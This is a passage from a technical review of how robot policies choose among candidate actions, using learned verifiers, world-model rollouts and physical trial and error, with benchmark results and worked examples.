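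The policy in this study also generates an image of what each action should lead to, and the researchers tried 17 ways of scoring candidates, most of them based on that image. Over full episodes, the best of the 17 succeeded 66.8% of the time, against 65.9% for a single sample, a difference that could be due to chance. One score, a progress rating from a vision-language model, was the same for every candidate at 79% of decisions, so it could not guide the choice in those cases.

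### RoboMonkey and the answer key

In June 2025, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, reported how coverage grows with the number of samples. They took 1,000 moments from recorded robot demonstrations, sampled up to 10,000 actions for each, and measured how far each sample was from the action the demonstrator had really taken. An oracle that knows the demonstrator's action and always picks the closest sample would cut the error of OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, by 59.3% at 10,000 samples. The error e followed an approximate power law in the number of samples k:

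log e ≈ log a + b log k

If the law held all the way from one sample to 10,000, each tenfold increase would remove about a fifth of the remaining error.

Most of the improvement in this curve comes from the oracle, which selects the sampled action closest to the correct one. When the oracle selects from more than 100 actions drawn uniformly at random, without any policy, the result also beats OpenVLA's own first choice, because at least one of that many random actions is likely to be close to the correct one. A robot can't select actions this way because it doesn't have the correct action to compare them with.

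RoboMonkey's trained verifier is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. To train it, the researchers sampled actions at recorded moments, compared them in pairs, and labelled the one closer to the demonstrator's action as the winner. This gave 20 million comparisons without any human labelling. The verifier learned scores R under the Bradley–Terry model, in which action A beats action B with probability

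1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

so scores of 2 and 1 mean a 73% chance that the first action is better. An extra term in the training objective pushed the gap between two scores to match the gap between the two errors.

With 64 samples, this verifier reduced the action error by 21%. According to the power law, always picking the best sample would have reduced it by roughly a third. V-GPS, an earlier verifier trained on recorded data with reinforcement learning, reduced the error by 6%, and its choices got worse when it had more than eight samples to choose from.

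A smaller action error is only useful if the robot succeeds more often. On a real arm with unfamiliar objects and instructions, RoboMonkey succeeded in 60% of 40 trials, against 35% for OpenVLA alone. On SIMPLER, a simulated copy of a similar set-up, it averaged 47.5%, about nine points above OpenVLA. The researchers had tried several sample sizes on each simulated task and reported the best, which makes the result look better. In *VeriSpace*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison with eight candidates on every task, and RoboMonkey raised OpenVLA's success rate only from 37.0% to 40.5%.

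The verifier also learns from its training label to favour actions like the demonstrator's, but similarity is only a proxy for whether an action works. If the demonstrator reached around the left side of the box, a clean reach around the right side counts as a large error, while a reach on the left that clips the box by a centimetre counts as a small one.

### Inventing mistakes to learn from

RoboMonkey scores small gripper movements. *Think Twice, Act Once* (Singhi, Bialas and colleagues, May 2026) applies the same idea to decisions such as "pick up the apple" or "go to the table". Its system, VEGAS, samples 16 candidate actions per step, each with a short written justification. The verifier generates its own written reasoning about each candidate five times, ending each time with a yes or a no, and the share of yes answers is the candidate's score.

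A verifier needs examples of wrong actions, but household datasets contain almost none because people record successes. The researchers therefore had OpenAI's o3 language model rewrite successful runs to include realistic mistakes. In a rewritten run, the robot might fetch an apple when the task called for a banana, put something on the sofa instead of the bed, or try to turn on a microwave it had not opened. o3 then explained what was right or wrong about each action. The researchers trained the verifier, a 3-billion-parameter model, on equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions.

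VEGAS ran on two simulated household benchmarks that test unfamiliar wordings and task structures:

| | LangR | EB-ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 65% | 44% |
| With the same base model as verifier, untrained | 64% | 44% |
| With the trained verifier | 71% | 49% |

The untrained verifier did not improve success, even though it started from the same base model as the trained one and chose from the same number of candidates. So the gain came from the training on mistakes. It was largest on tasks with more objects than the policy had been trained on, where success at rearranging several objects rose from 64% to 82%.

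On LangR, o3 judged that at least one candidate was correct 68% of the time with two samples, 79% with four and 89% with ten, so coverage was not the main obstacle. Coverage still rose more slowly than it would with independent samples, for which 68% at two would imply 90% at four and more than 99% at ten. In the remaining cases, the policy presumably misreads the situation every time.

The trained verifier can misread them too. When Singhi and colleagues removed the camera image and gave the verifier only the action and the policy's written justification, it did equally well on LangR and only slightly worse on EB-ALFRED (47.5% against 49%). So it was mostly checking whether the action followed from the policy's account of the scene, and could hardly detect errors in that account. On the EB-ALFRED tasks that describe objects by their appearance, success fell from 48% to 41%. The benchmarks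 also assume that the robot carries out each chosen action correctly, so the results exclude execution failures such as a slipping gripper.

All this takes 96 model calls per step instead of one. Run in parallel, they raise the time per step from 3 seconds to 8. Eight seconds is acceptable for deciding which room to go to, but much too slow for steering a gripper.

### Training the policy or training the verifier

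*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) compares using a fixed set of extra training data to improve the policy with using it to build a verifier. Jacky Kwok, the first author, also led the RoboMonkey work.

The extra data consisted of reworded instructions. Robot policies are surprisingly sensitive to wording, and one that can "put the carrot on the plate" may fail to "balance the carrot on the ceramic platter". The researchers expanded the instructions in a large set of robot recordings sixteenfold. They then compared fine-tuning π0, a widely used vision-language-action model, on the expanded set with leaving π0 unchanged and training a verifier called CoVer on the same data.

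CoVer needs no examples of failure, real or invented. In each training batch it receives many situations, each with its instruction and the action that went with it, and it learns to match them up. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between situation i and action j, training minimises

−log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) )

and the same quantity in the other direction, from actions to situations. The loss is small when each situation resembles its own action more than any other in the batch. With 32,768 examples per batch, every correct action competes with 32,767 that belong to other situations.

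Before the robot moves, a vision-language model looks at the scene and rewrites the user's instruction in eight ways. At each step, π0 proposes five action chunks for each wording, 40 in total. CoVer scores them all against the original instruction, picks the wording with the highest average score, and then picks the highest-scoring chunk for that wording.

The tests used deliberately awkward instructions in SIMPLER, with four familiar tasks and three that added unfamiliar objects and clutter:

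| System | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0 alone | 41.5% | 29.7% |
| π0 trained on the reworded instructions | 44.0% | 48.7% |
| π0 with CoVer | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| Both | 65.5% | 62.0% |
| π0 with RoboMonkey's verifier | 7.5% | 24.7% |

The verifier alone beat the extra policy training by 13 points on familiar tasks and 12 on unfamiliar ones. The paper's abstract reports gains of 22 and 13 points, but those compare the combination of both methods with policy training alone. The researchers estimate that training the policy on reworded instructions took 16 times as much computation as the original fine-tuning, while the verifier approach took 3.8 times as much. These figures exclude the computation needed to generate 40 candidates at every step while the robot is in use.

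This is a good result for verification, but the test suited it. The instructions were hard to understand, CoVer is trained mainly to judge whether an action fits an instruction, and its system rewords the instruction first. Rewording alone doesn't explain the gain, since π0 with one randomly chosen rewording scored 42.3% and 28.7%, about the same as without rewording. Nobody has shown that the same trade would help on tasks where the robot interprets the instruction correctly but misses by a few millimetres. When CoVer chose among 16 candidates, it reduced the distance to the demonstrator's action by only 11%.

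CoVer also misclassifies many actions. In a test of distinguishing matching actions from randomly chosen ones, it had a precision of 0.765 and a recall of 0.780. If the test contained equal numbers of each, CoVer accepted 78% of the matching actions and about 24% of the random ones, close to the rates for the invented verifier in the worked example.

The last row of the table shows the risk of using a verifier with a different policy. π0 did much worse with RoboMonkey's verifier than with none. The verifier had learned from OpenVLA's actions, which are distributed differently from π0's. It also judges single movements, so choosing step by step broke up the chunks of movements that π0 produces. *Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) describes a more cautious approach that uses new candidate data and a separate verifier for each of three stages in training a single policy. Yet the VEGAS verifier raised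 the success rate of a policy it had never trained with, and which was more than 20 times its size, from 30% to 38%. Perhaps this is because a command such as "pick up the apple" means the same thing whichever model proposes it, unlike a string of joint movements.

### Confidence, direction and depth

*Verifier-Free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes MG-Select, which scores candidate actions by the policy's own confidence instead of using a separate verifier. It works with policies that output an action as a series of numerical codes, each with a probability that depends on the codes before it. MG-Select computes these probabilities twice, once normally and once with the instruction or the arm's own position blanked out. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, summed over the first few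 codes.

Suppose that without the instruction, the policy is split evenly between reaching left and reaching right. The divergence is 0.51 if the instruction changes the split to 90/10, but only 0.02 if the split becomes 60/40. A high score means the instruction greatly changed what the policy proposed.

In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen with 24 tasks, selection raised the success rate of a policy called π0-FAST from 40.2% to 43.7%. Extra training with inputs blanked at random raised it to 42.7% without selection, and the two together raised it to 48.1%. On the pick-and-place tasks, which improved most, the extra training accounted for 11.5 of the 14 points gained. Choosing the candidate to which the policy gave the highest probability achieved 46.8% overall, so the more elaborate score added little. The elaborate score did better on a real arm with unfamiliar objects, where success rose from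 53.1% to 71.9% over 32 trials without extra training.

The signal fails when the policy is confident and wrong. If the policy takes "the red can" to mean the wrong can, the instruction may still change its behaviour a lot, which produces a high score. The best input to blank out also differs between benchmarks. In SIMPLER it was the arm's position, because the policy had practically memorised how to pick and place without using the instruction.

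*RoVer* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small trained verifier with 0.2 billion parameters. The verifier scores each candidate action and predicts a direction in which to change it, such as "slightly lower and to the left". The system generates new candidates along that direction and scores those as well, so it aims to improve the set of candidates as well as the choice among them. On two of the three policies tested, guided candidates did better than the same number of random variations.

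On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which the robot attempts five tasks in a row, RoVer raised the rate at which one policy completed all five from 50.0% to 59.2%. On a real robot, it raised average success from 72.9% to 88.6% over 70 trials per system, with most of the gain on objects in new positions. Processing the camera image once and reusing the result for every candidate reduced the time for ten candidates from 0.41 to 0.09 seconds.

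Like RoboMonkey, RoVer labels actions by how close they are to the demonstrator's, which Dai and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. It also scores only the first action of a chunk, so the robot executes the rest unchecked. RoVer's gains were erratic for a policy that produced chunks.

VeriSpace adds geometry. Two reaches can look almost identical in a flat image although one clears the box and the other hits it. Zhao and colleagues therefore give their verifier a depth map, converted into three-dimensional positions. Before scoring, the verifier reasons in words about where the gripper, the object and the target are, and whether the action would bring the scene closer to the goal. They compared it with three other methods on four SIMPLER tasks, with 50 trials of each and eight candidates per decision:

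| Selection method | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 57.0% |
| V-GPS | 36.0% | 53.5% |
| MG-Select | 39.0% | 57.5% |
| RoboMonkey | 40.5% | 58.5% |
| VeriSpace | 55.0% | 60.5% |

Without the depth information, VeriSpace reached only 42.0% with OpenVLA, so most of its lead depends on that information. With the stronger policy, every method's gain was small, and 3.5 points is only seven trials out of 200. But on a real arm, VeriSpace raised the same policy from 58.3% to 72.3% over 300 trials.

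VeriSpace raised OpenVLA's success rate at block stacking from 28% to 62% but left π0-FAST's at 28%. π0-FAST's eight candidates may have been too similar and rarely included a good one, in which case no verifier could have helped. This is a guess, because the study did not measure how often the candidates included a good one. Adding candidates helped little even with OpenVLA, which succeeded 55% of the time with 8 candidates and 56% with 32. On the longest tasks in another benchmark, LIBERO, OpenVLA improved only from 53.1% to 53.7%.

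### Learning from how attempts ended

VeriSpace's training pairs, like those of RoboMonkey and RoVer, reward closeness to a demonstrator. The alternative is to let the policy act, record whether each attempt succeeded, and train the verifier on that. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DiVeR*, do this by giving every action in a successful run the label 1 and every action in a failed run the label 0. With equal amounts of both kinds of data, the ideal verifier f satisfies

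log( f / (1 − f) ) = log( ρ⁺ / ρ⁻ )

where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ measure how common that action in that situation is among successes and failures. An action three times as common in successful runs scores log 3, or 1.1. A clean reach around the right side of the box can now score well, even if no demonstrator ever went that way.

The labels are crude, however. A run may fail because of one bad grasp after 50 perfectly good movements, and all 51 actions get the label 0. Park and colleagues reduce the damage by giving more weight to the moments when the choice matters. At each moment they sample several actions from the policy and measure how much these differ. While the arm moves through empty space they are nearly the same, but just before a grasp they spread out. The weight is

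w = exp(βũ)

where ũ is the spread at that moment, in standard deviations from the run's average, and β sets how strongly it counts. At β = 1, a moment two standard deviations above average counts 7.4 times as much as an average one.

Across simulated and real tasks, the resulting verifier improved success by up to 13.6 points over a single sample and up to 3.4 points over the strongest rival method. It also beat a verifier built on a vision-language model by 4.6 points and scored candidates more than 700 times faster. This kind of spread cannot show when the policy is consistently wrong, but in those cases there is no good candidate to select.

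*Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also labels actions by how the run ended, and gives its verifier recent observations and executed actions as additional input. For the arm, this could include an image of the cup taken before the gripper blocked the view.

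## Why the chosen plan tends to look better than it is

When an agent compares several plans and executes the one with the highest score, the result is usually worse than expected from its score. This happens whether the scores come from a verifier or a world model, and even if they are right on average. The result falls short because prediction errors build up over the steps of a plan, choosing the highest score favours plans that the model has overrated, and a thorough search finds plans unlike anything in the model's training data.

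### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a world model predicts each step of a plan correctly 98% of the time, independently of the other steps. The chance that it predicts every step correctly is 82% for a 10-step plan (0.98¹⁰), 36% for 50 steps, and 13% for 100. Some mistakes don't matter, since a model can get a shadow wrong and still predict correctly that the arm will reach the cup. But if its prediction of the gripper's position is off by a few centimetres, every later prediction starts from the wrong position.

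Prediction errors can make a plan look better or worse than it is. But the chosen plan usually does worse than predicted, because the agent chose it for working well in the predicted states, and it may not suit the states that actually occur.

The *simulation lemma* gives an upper limit on how much these errors can distort a plan's predicted return. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved an early version around 2000. For each state and action, the lemma measures the model's error as the L1 distance between the true and predicted probabilities of the possible next states, which is the sum of the absolute differences. If the model predicts that a push always moves the box, but the box actually sticks 2% of the time, the distance is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04.

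Let e be the largest such distance for any state and action, let rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, and assume the model has the rewards right. Then for any policy, including a fixed plan, the expected return V in the real environment and the expected return V̂ in the model satisfy

|V − V̂| ≤ γ · e · Rmax / (2(1 − γ)²)

The bound is the sum of the largest errors each step can add, after discounting. If a step ends in the wrong state, the return from there on can be wrong by at most Rmax/(1 − γ), the largest return possible. A distance of e means that at most e/2 of the probability is in the wrong place, so each step adds an error of at most (e/2) × Rmax/(1 − γ). With discounting, these errors have a total weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying the maximum error per step by this weight gives the bound.

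The factor 1/(1 − γ) therefore appears twice, once because a mistake affects all later rewards and once because a long task has many steps at which to make one. With e = 0.04 and Rmax = 1, the bound at γ = 0.9 is 1.8, compared with a largest possible return of 10. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 198, which is uninformative because the largest possible return is only 100. For the bound at γ = 0.99 to fall to a tenth of the largest return, e would have to be about 0.002, which means misplacing only 0.1% of the probability at each step.

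This is a worst case, and real errors often partly cancel. A bigger problem is that the lemma requires the limit e to hold in every state the plan might reach, but researchers can only measure a learned model's error where they have data.

Models that generate video also become less accurate as a rollout goes on. Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Robot World Models*, attribute this to training, where a model predicts the next frames from real earlier frames. In a long rollout, it has to work from frames it generated itself. Flaws in one clip then cause larger flaws in the next, and in one of their examples a bowl dissolves into a blob within seconds.

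*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this decline over 40-second rollouts, using a distance between the statistics of generated and real video, where lower is better. For the open video model Wan 2.2, the distance rose from 169 in the first eight seconds to 300 in the last eight. For Stable Video Diffusion, an older model, it rose from 174 to 444. For a version of Wan 2.1 with a memory that always keeps the first frame, it nearly tripled, from 35 to 98, but even the last eight seconds were closer to real video than the first eight seconds of Wan 2.1 without the memory.

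### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the highest of several uncertain estimates creates a bias that James Smith and Robert Winkler named the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. Suppose the arm has ten plans that each work 70% of the time, and the world model's estimate for each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. The estimate for a plan picked before seeing the estimates is right on average, but the highest estimate is too high by an average of 1.54 standard deviations, so that plan appears to work 85% of the time. With 100 such plans, the average excess is 2.51 standard deviations, and the chosen plan appears to work 95% of the time when it still works only 70% of the time.

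The size of the bias depends on how often at least one error in a batch is large. A single error falls below 1.5 standard deviations 93.3% of the time, but in a batch of ten, all the errors do so only 0.933¹⁰ = 50% of the time.

Some plans are usually better than others, so choosing the one with the highest estimate still helps. Suppose the true success rates vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the estimation error has a standard deviation of 10 points. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²) = 11.2 points, and the highest of ten is about 87% on average. The true success rate of that plan averages about 73%. Choosing it therefore gains about 3 points over the average plan, although its estimate suggests a gain of 17.

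An agent that knows these two standard deviations can correct for the bias by moving each estimate toward the average. Here it would multiply each estimate's distance from 70% by 5²/(5² + 10²) = 0.2. This corrects the forecast, but it can change which plan wins only if the errors differ in size. For example, an estimate of 85% with a typical error of 10 points falls to 73%, while an estimate of 78% with a typical error of 3 points falls to 76%, so the second plan is the better choice.

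Another solution is to estimate the chosen plan's success again with a second model that was not used to choose it, preferably one trained on separate data. As long as the two models' errors are independent, the choice does not inflate the new estimate.

However, errors are often not independent across plans. If the model underestimates the box's height, it overrates every plan that reaches over the box. Choosing among those plans then adds less bias, but the error will favour all of them over plans that reach around the box.

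### Plans unlike the training data

The optimiser's curse arises even in a fixed batch of plans. The cross-entropy method also keeps moving its search toward the best-scoring plans, so if the model scores some kind of plan too highly, the search moves toward plans of that kind. Researchers call this *model exploitation*.

Suppose the people who recorded the training data always kept the arm's elbow clear of the box. The data then contains no collisions, so the model may predict that the elbow passes straight through a corner. That route is the shortest, so it gets the best score. Random sampling might miss it, but a longer search is more likely to find it, so extra computation can make the chosen plan worse. A similar effect may explain why EV-WM's own plans usually outscored the recorded demonstrations but worked less often.

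Robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so models have few failures to learn from. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe models that show an object rising with the gripper even though the gripper missed it. To measure this, they changed the end point of recorded movements in 160 test cases, generated a video of each, and had three people look for errors. Before their own model had any training on such cases, objects responded implausibly to the robot in 48% of its videos. Yet the arm in those videos followed its commanded path more closely than in videos from any of the four rival models. A model can therefore predict the robot's motion well and still be wrong about how objects respond to it.

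In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six earlier models on 100 successful and 100 failed runs. A separate network inferred the robot's actions from each generated video. For all six models, the inferred actions were further from the commanded ones when the real run had failed. The difference was slight for some models, but OSCAR's error was 0.445 on successful runs and 0.712 on failed ones. Tu and colleagues think the models drift toward the successful outcomes they were trained on.

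### Remedies and what they cost

An *ensemble* is a set of models that learn the same task from different starting points or different samples of the data. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce, so their disagreement is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty. The planner can subtract a multiple of it from each plan's score. With five models, invented predictions for two of the arm's plans might look like this:

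| Plan | Predicted chance of success | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach over the box | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Move the box first | 0.75, 0.73, 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

The penalty reverses the order of the plans. The same pessimism can also make a robot's exploration safer. But five models need about five times as much computation as one, someone has to choose how heavily to weight the penalty, and it can reject a good plan just because the plan is unfamiliar. A worse problem is that models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. If none of the training data includes a missed grasp, all five models may predict success with high confidence.

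Shorter rollouts give errors fewer steps to build up and keep the search closer to states the robot has observed. But a short horizon can hide the benefit of moving an obstacle first, and SCOUT's success rate fell by about ten points when it planned one action ahead instead of two. A learned estimate of what happens after the last simulated step can extend the planner's horizon, but it has its own errors.

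Frequent replanning starts each rollout from a new observation, so the errors in one prediction don't carry over to the next decision. But the robot has to wait for each new plan, which took 16 seconds per action with V-JEPA 2. Replanning also can't undo an action already taken or correct errors about things the camera can't see.

Bardhan and colleagues instead train the model on its own output. Starting from one real observation, the model generates up to nine clips in a row, then 16 alternative continuations. Training favours the continuations that look most like the real recording. In a blind comparison, people preferred the resulting videos 80% of the time. But the method needs a real recording of what followed each action sequence. The researchers also measured only how closely the videos matched reality, not whether the videos led to better plans.

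Training on failures is meant to make a model predict fewer false successes. Real recordings of failures are scarce, so Tu and colleagues created failures by changing the actions in recorded successes, for example by reopening the gripper after it had closed on an object. Their model, HF-WM, generated four videos for each changed sequence. One scorer checked whether the robot in the video followed the actions, and a vision-language model answered eight yes-or-no questions about physical plausibility, such as whether anything floated without support. Training favoured the videos with the higher combined scores.

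This reduced the error in the inferred actions on failed runs from 0.376 to 0.336. When the researchers used only the plausibility score, exploitation occurred again, this time of the scorer by the training process, and the model tended to produce nearly motionless scenes, which are physically plausible but don't follow the commands.

Li and colleagues had annotators mark visible defects in about 45,000 videos and trained a vision-language model to predict their labels. They then used the model's scores to guide further training of the world model, DreamTrue. The share of videos with implausible interactions fell from 48% to 6%. A rival model, GE-Sim 2.0, had a rate of 7.5%, but 160 cases are too few to tell whether the two models really differ. The vision-language model's labels for interactions matched people's 83% of the time. It can only assess what the camera shows, so it may score a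 grasp highly when the gripper hides a gap between its finger and the cup.

Neither method shows what would really have happened after the changed actions. A video of the cup slipping out of the gripper can look plausible even if the real cup would not have slipped.

In *Physical Canvas*, Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used real outcomes to train PhysCanvas, a world model that predicts both camera images and touch readings. They trained a small network on real runs to recognise from an image whether the task was complete. They then trained the world model so that this network would classify a generated image the same way as the real one, whether as a success or a failure. Over four real tasks, the average correlation between predicted and real success rates rose from 0.602 to 0.885. Two standard measures of image similarity got worse, while others improved. The method needs real runs of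 each task.

### Predicted and real success rates

Researchers also use world models as *policy evaluators*, running a robot policy inside the model to estimate how often it would succeed on the robot. They do this to save time, because testing a policy on a real robot is slow. Ma and colleagues report that testing the OpenVLA policy in 2,500 real runs took 100 hours of human work. These studies also provide some of the best evidence on how far to trust imagined outcomes, because they compare those outcomes with real or physically simulated ones.

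Tu and colleagues tested HF-WM on six policies that had each attempted the same 90 tasks on real robots. HF-WM generated the rest of the video from the first camera image and the recorded actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 judged whether the task succeeded. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by 2.41 points on average.

Li and colleagues did a similar test with 240 runs of two-armed tasks, but took the true outcomes from a physics simulator. People judged the generated videos. The runs were divided into 24 groups of ten, one for each combination of policy, task and visual setting. DreamTrue's success rates were off by an average of 7.08 points per group. Those of an earlier world model, Ctrl-World, were off by 12.92 points, largely because its videos showed completed tasks after failed grasps. Of the 109 successes it predicted, 26 were false.

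*Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (Lv, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested its model, SkeLAM, on 105 real runs by seven policies. Only nine of the runs succeeded, and SkeLAM reproduced three of those successes. The reported accuracy figures imply that it also predicted success for seven runs that failed.

| World model | Source of true outcomes | Runs | Correlation of success rates | Average error | Predicted successes that were true |
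|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HF-WM | Real robots | 540 | 0.983 (6 policies) | 2.4 points | Not reported |
| DreamTrue | Physics simulator | 240 | 0.964 (24 groups) | 7.1 points | 85 of 97 |
| SkeLAM | Real robots | 105 | 0.609 (7 policies) | 4.8 points | 3 of 10 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the policies, tasks and judges differed. SkeLAM's average error looks smaller than DreamTrue's mainly because its policies almost always failed. On the same runs, a model that always predicted failure would have had an average error of 8.6 points and judged 96 runs correctly, compared with 92 for SkeLAM. Correlations over six or seven policies are also imprecise.

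All three tests were probably easier than forecasting a new plan, because the recorded actions they used could contain hints about the outcome that an untried plan lacks. The policy chose those actions while responding to images of the actual run, on a real robot or in the physics simulator. If a robot missed the cup and went back for it, the recorded actions include the second attempt, which strongly suggests that the first one failed.

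Ma and colleagues' benchmark avoids this by letting the policy respond to the generated images. They took 324,000 short video segments from the entries of more than 100 teams in a public competition and chained them into full runs of 20 to 30 segments. People gave each run with the right outcome a 3 or 2, depending on how good the video was, and each run with the wrong outcome a 1 or 0.

Next, they checked which automatic measures of video quality correlated with high scores. The best was how stable the main objects looked from frame to frame, with a correlation of 0.88. Background stability had a correlation of −0.45, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background but is useless for judging a policy. A vision-language model's rating of physical interaction also failed to predict high scores, with a correlation of −0.11.

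Measures of image quality also correlated well with the scores from 0 to 3, partly because those scores reward good video. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with World-in-World, where visual quality did not reliably lead to success.

Ma and colleagues used the results to design their own world model, also called GigaWorld-1. It keeps the first frame in memory and receives the robot's actions as images aligned with the camera view. In a test on a smaller model, a measure of how closely the arm followed its intended path rose from 0.16 to 0.35 when the actions were given in this form. They report that GigaWorld-1 beats strong competing models by 14.9% on their main measure of agreement with real outcomes.

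### From a policy's average to a single plan

A model can rank policies well even if it is often wrong about individual runs, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Across 240 runs, DreamTrue predicted success for 12 that failed and failure for 11 that succeeded, so its total of 97 predicted successes was only one more than the true 96.

Ranking can survive even when the errors don't cancel. Let p be a policy's true success rate, a the share of failures that the model takes for successes, and b the share of successes that it takes for failures. The predicted success rate is then

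p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

A better policy gets a higher predicted success rate as long as a and b are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1. SkeLAM's results give a = 7/96 (about 0.07) and b = 6/9 (about 0.67). At these rates, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time would get a prediction of 12.5%, and one that succeeds 60% of the time would get 23%. Both predictions are too low, but they rank the policies correctly. Over 90 independent runs of each policy, the better one would have the higher predicted rate about 97% of the time.

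With a single run of each policy, the model would rate the better one higher 20% of the time, the worse one higher 10% of the time, and both the same 70% of the time. An agent choosing between two plans for the cup usually faces the same problem, because it has only one or a few imagined runs of each.

The ranking can also be wrong if a and b differ between policies. A model that predicts success after missed grasps will overrate a policy that often misses, compared with one that fails by picking up the wrong object.

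The reliability of a predicted success also depends on the share of candidate plans that are good. In the DreamTrue test, 40% of the runs actually succeeded, and 88% of predicted successes were correct. If only 10% of the plans worked and the model's error rates stayed the same, 54% of predicted successes would be correct.

Tu and colleagues also used HF-WM to choose actions. On 90 simulated household tasks, the policy proposed four action chunks at each decision, HF-WM predicted a short video of each, and a separate model scored the videos. Success rose from 27.8% to 30.0%, which would be two extra successes if the robot tried each task once. This test differed from the policy comparison in several ways, including the robot's environment and the judge. But four proposals from the same policy are probably much more alike than six different policies, so the differences to detect are smaller,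 and each decision relies on one video per proposal instead of an average over 90 runs.

The policy comparisons also don't test for model exploitation, because nobody had optimised those policies to score well in the world model. Xing and colleagues did optimise policies inside PhysCanvas, then tested them on a real robot. The average success rate of one policy, π0.5, rose from 59.1% to 70.8% across four tasks, so the imagined practice helped in reality. Success at turning a Rubik's Cube rose from 51.6% to 73.3%, but success at unscrewing a bottle cap fell slightly, from 88.3% to 86.6%.

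## Trying candidate plans in the physical world

A physical trial can reveal things that a verifier or world model leaves out, such as the weight of the box in front of the cup. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise gives friction and misalignment as examples of what interaction reveals. But trials take a lot of resources, so an agent limited to ten has to choose which plans to try and when to stop.

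### Intelligent Trial and Error

*Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015) describes a robot that needed only about ten trials to find a gait that still worked after it was damaged. The robot had six legs, 18 motors and a camera for estimating its own speed, and the researchers damaged it in several ways. It used an algorithm called Intelligent Trial and Error to test different gaits until it found one that worked, without diagnosing the damage.

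Most of the computation happens in simulation, before the robot is damaged. A gait depends on 36 numbers, far too many to tune in a few trials. The researchers sorted gaits by six numbers, the share of time each leg touches the ground, and rounded each to one of five values, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 types of gait. An algorithm called MAP-Elites looks for the fastest gait of each type. It starts with 400 random gaits, then repeatedly copies a stored gait, changes the copy at random and simulates it on an intact robot. It keeps the copy if it is the first of its type or faster than the stored gait of that type. After 40 million simulations, which took two weeks on a 16-core computer, the map held about 13,000 gaits and their simulated speeds.

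Damage makes these speeds inaccurate, some more than others. A gait that hardly used the broken leg may still work well. The robot looks for such gaits with *Bayesian optimisation*, a method for finding the best option when each measurement takes a lot of time or effort. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses the model to choose the next trial, and updates the model with the result.

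The model here is a *Gaussian process*, which gives every gait x a predicted speed μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). Let P(x) be the simulated speed of gait x, let p list the speeds measured in trials so far, and let s list the simulated speeds of those same gaits. Then

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(p − s)

σ²(x) = 1 − kᵀK⁻¹k

The difference p − s gives the simulation's errors. The vector k lists how similar x is to each gait already tried, and the matrix K holds the similarities among those gaits, plus a small allowance for measurement noise. Similarity is 1 for gaits with the same six numbers and falls towards 0 as the numbers diverge. The robot therefore corrects each prediction using the errors it found in similar gaits, and becomes more certain about gaits that resemble those it has tried.

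The next trial is the gait with the highest value of

μ(x) + κσ(x)

The first term favours gaits that should be fast, and the second favours gaits unlike those already tried. The researchers set κ to only 0.05 because they had already done most of the exploring in simulation. The robot stops searching once it has tried a gait at least 90% as fast as the highest speed predicted in the updated map.

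Suppose the map holds only four gaits. Gaits A and B both rely on the broken leg and have a similarity of 0.75, while every other pair has a similarity of 0. The predicted speeds, in metres per second, change like this over three invented trials:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trial | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| After A walks at 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| After C walks at 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
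| After D walks at 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

All four gaits start with an uncertainty of 1, so the robot first tries A, the fastest in simulation. A is 0.20 slower than predicted, which lowers the prediction for B by 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15. B's uncertainty falls to √(1 − 0.75²) = 0.66. The robot tries C next, and it is also slower than predicted. The best measured speed is still 0.12, less than 90% of the 0.15 predicted for B, so the search continues. B now scores 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.66 = 0.183, while D scores 0.14 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.19. The robot tries D because its higher uncertainty outweighs its lower predicted speed. D walks at 0.20 and no prediction is higher, so the search stops.

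The robot never tried B, which might have let it walk at 0.25. The stopping rule compares a measurement with predictions, so it can end the search too early if the predictions are too low.

On the real robot, the researchers ran 40 tests in each of six conditions. They compared the gaits it found with a standard hand-designed gait:

| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Gait found, median (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
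| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
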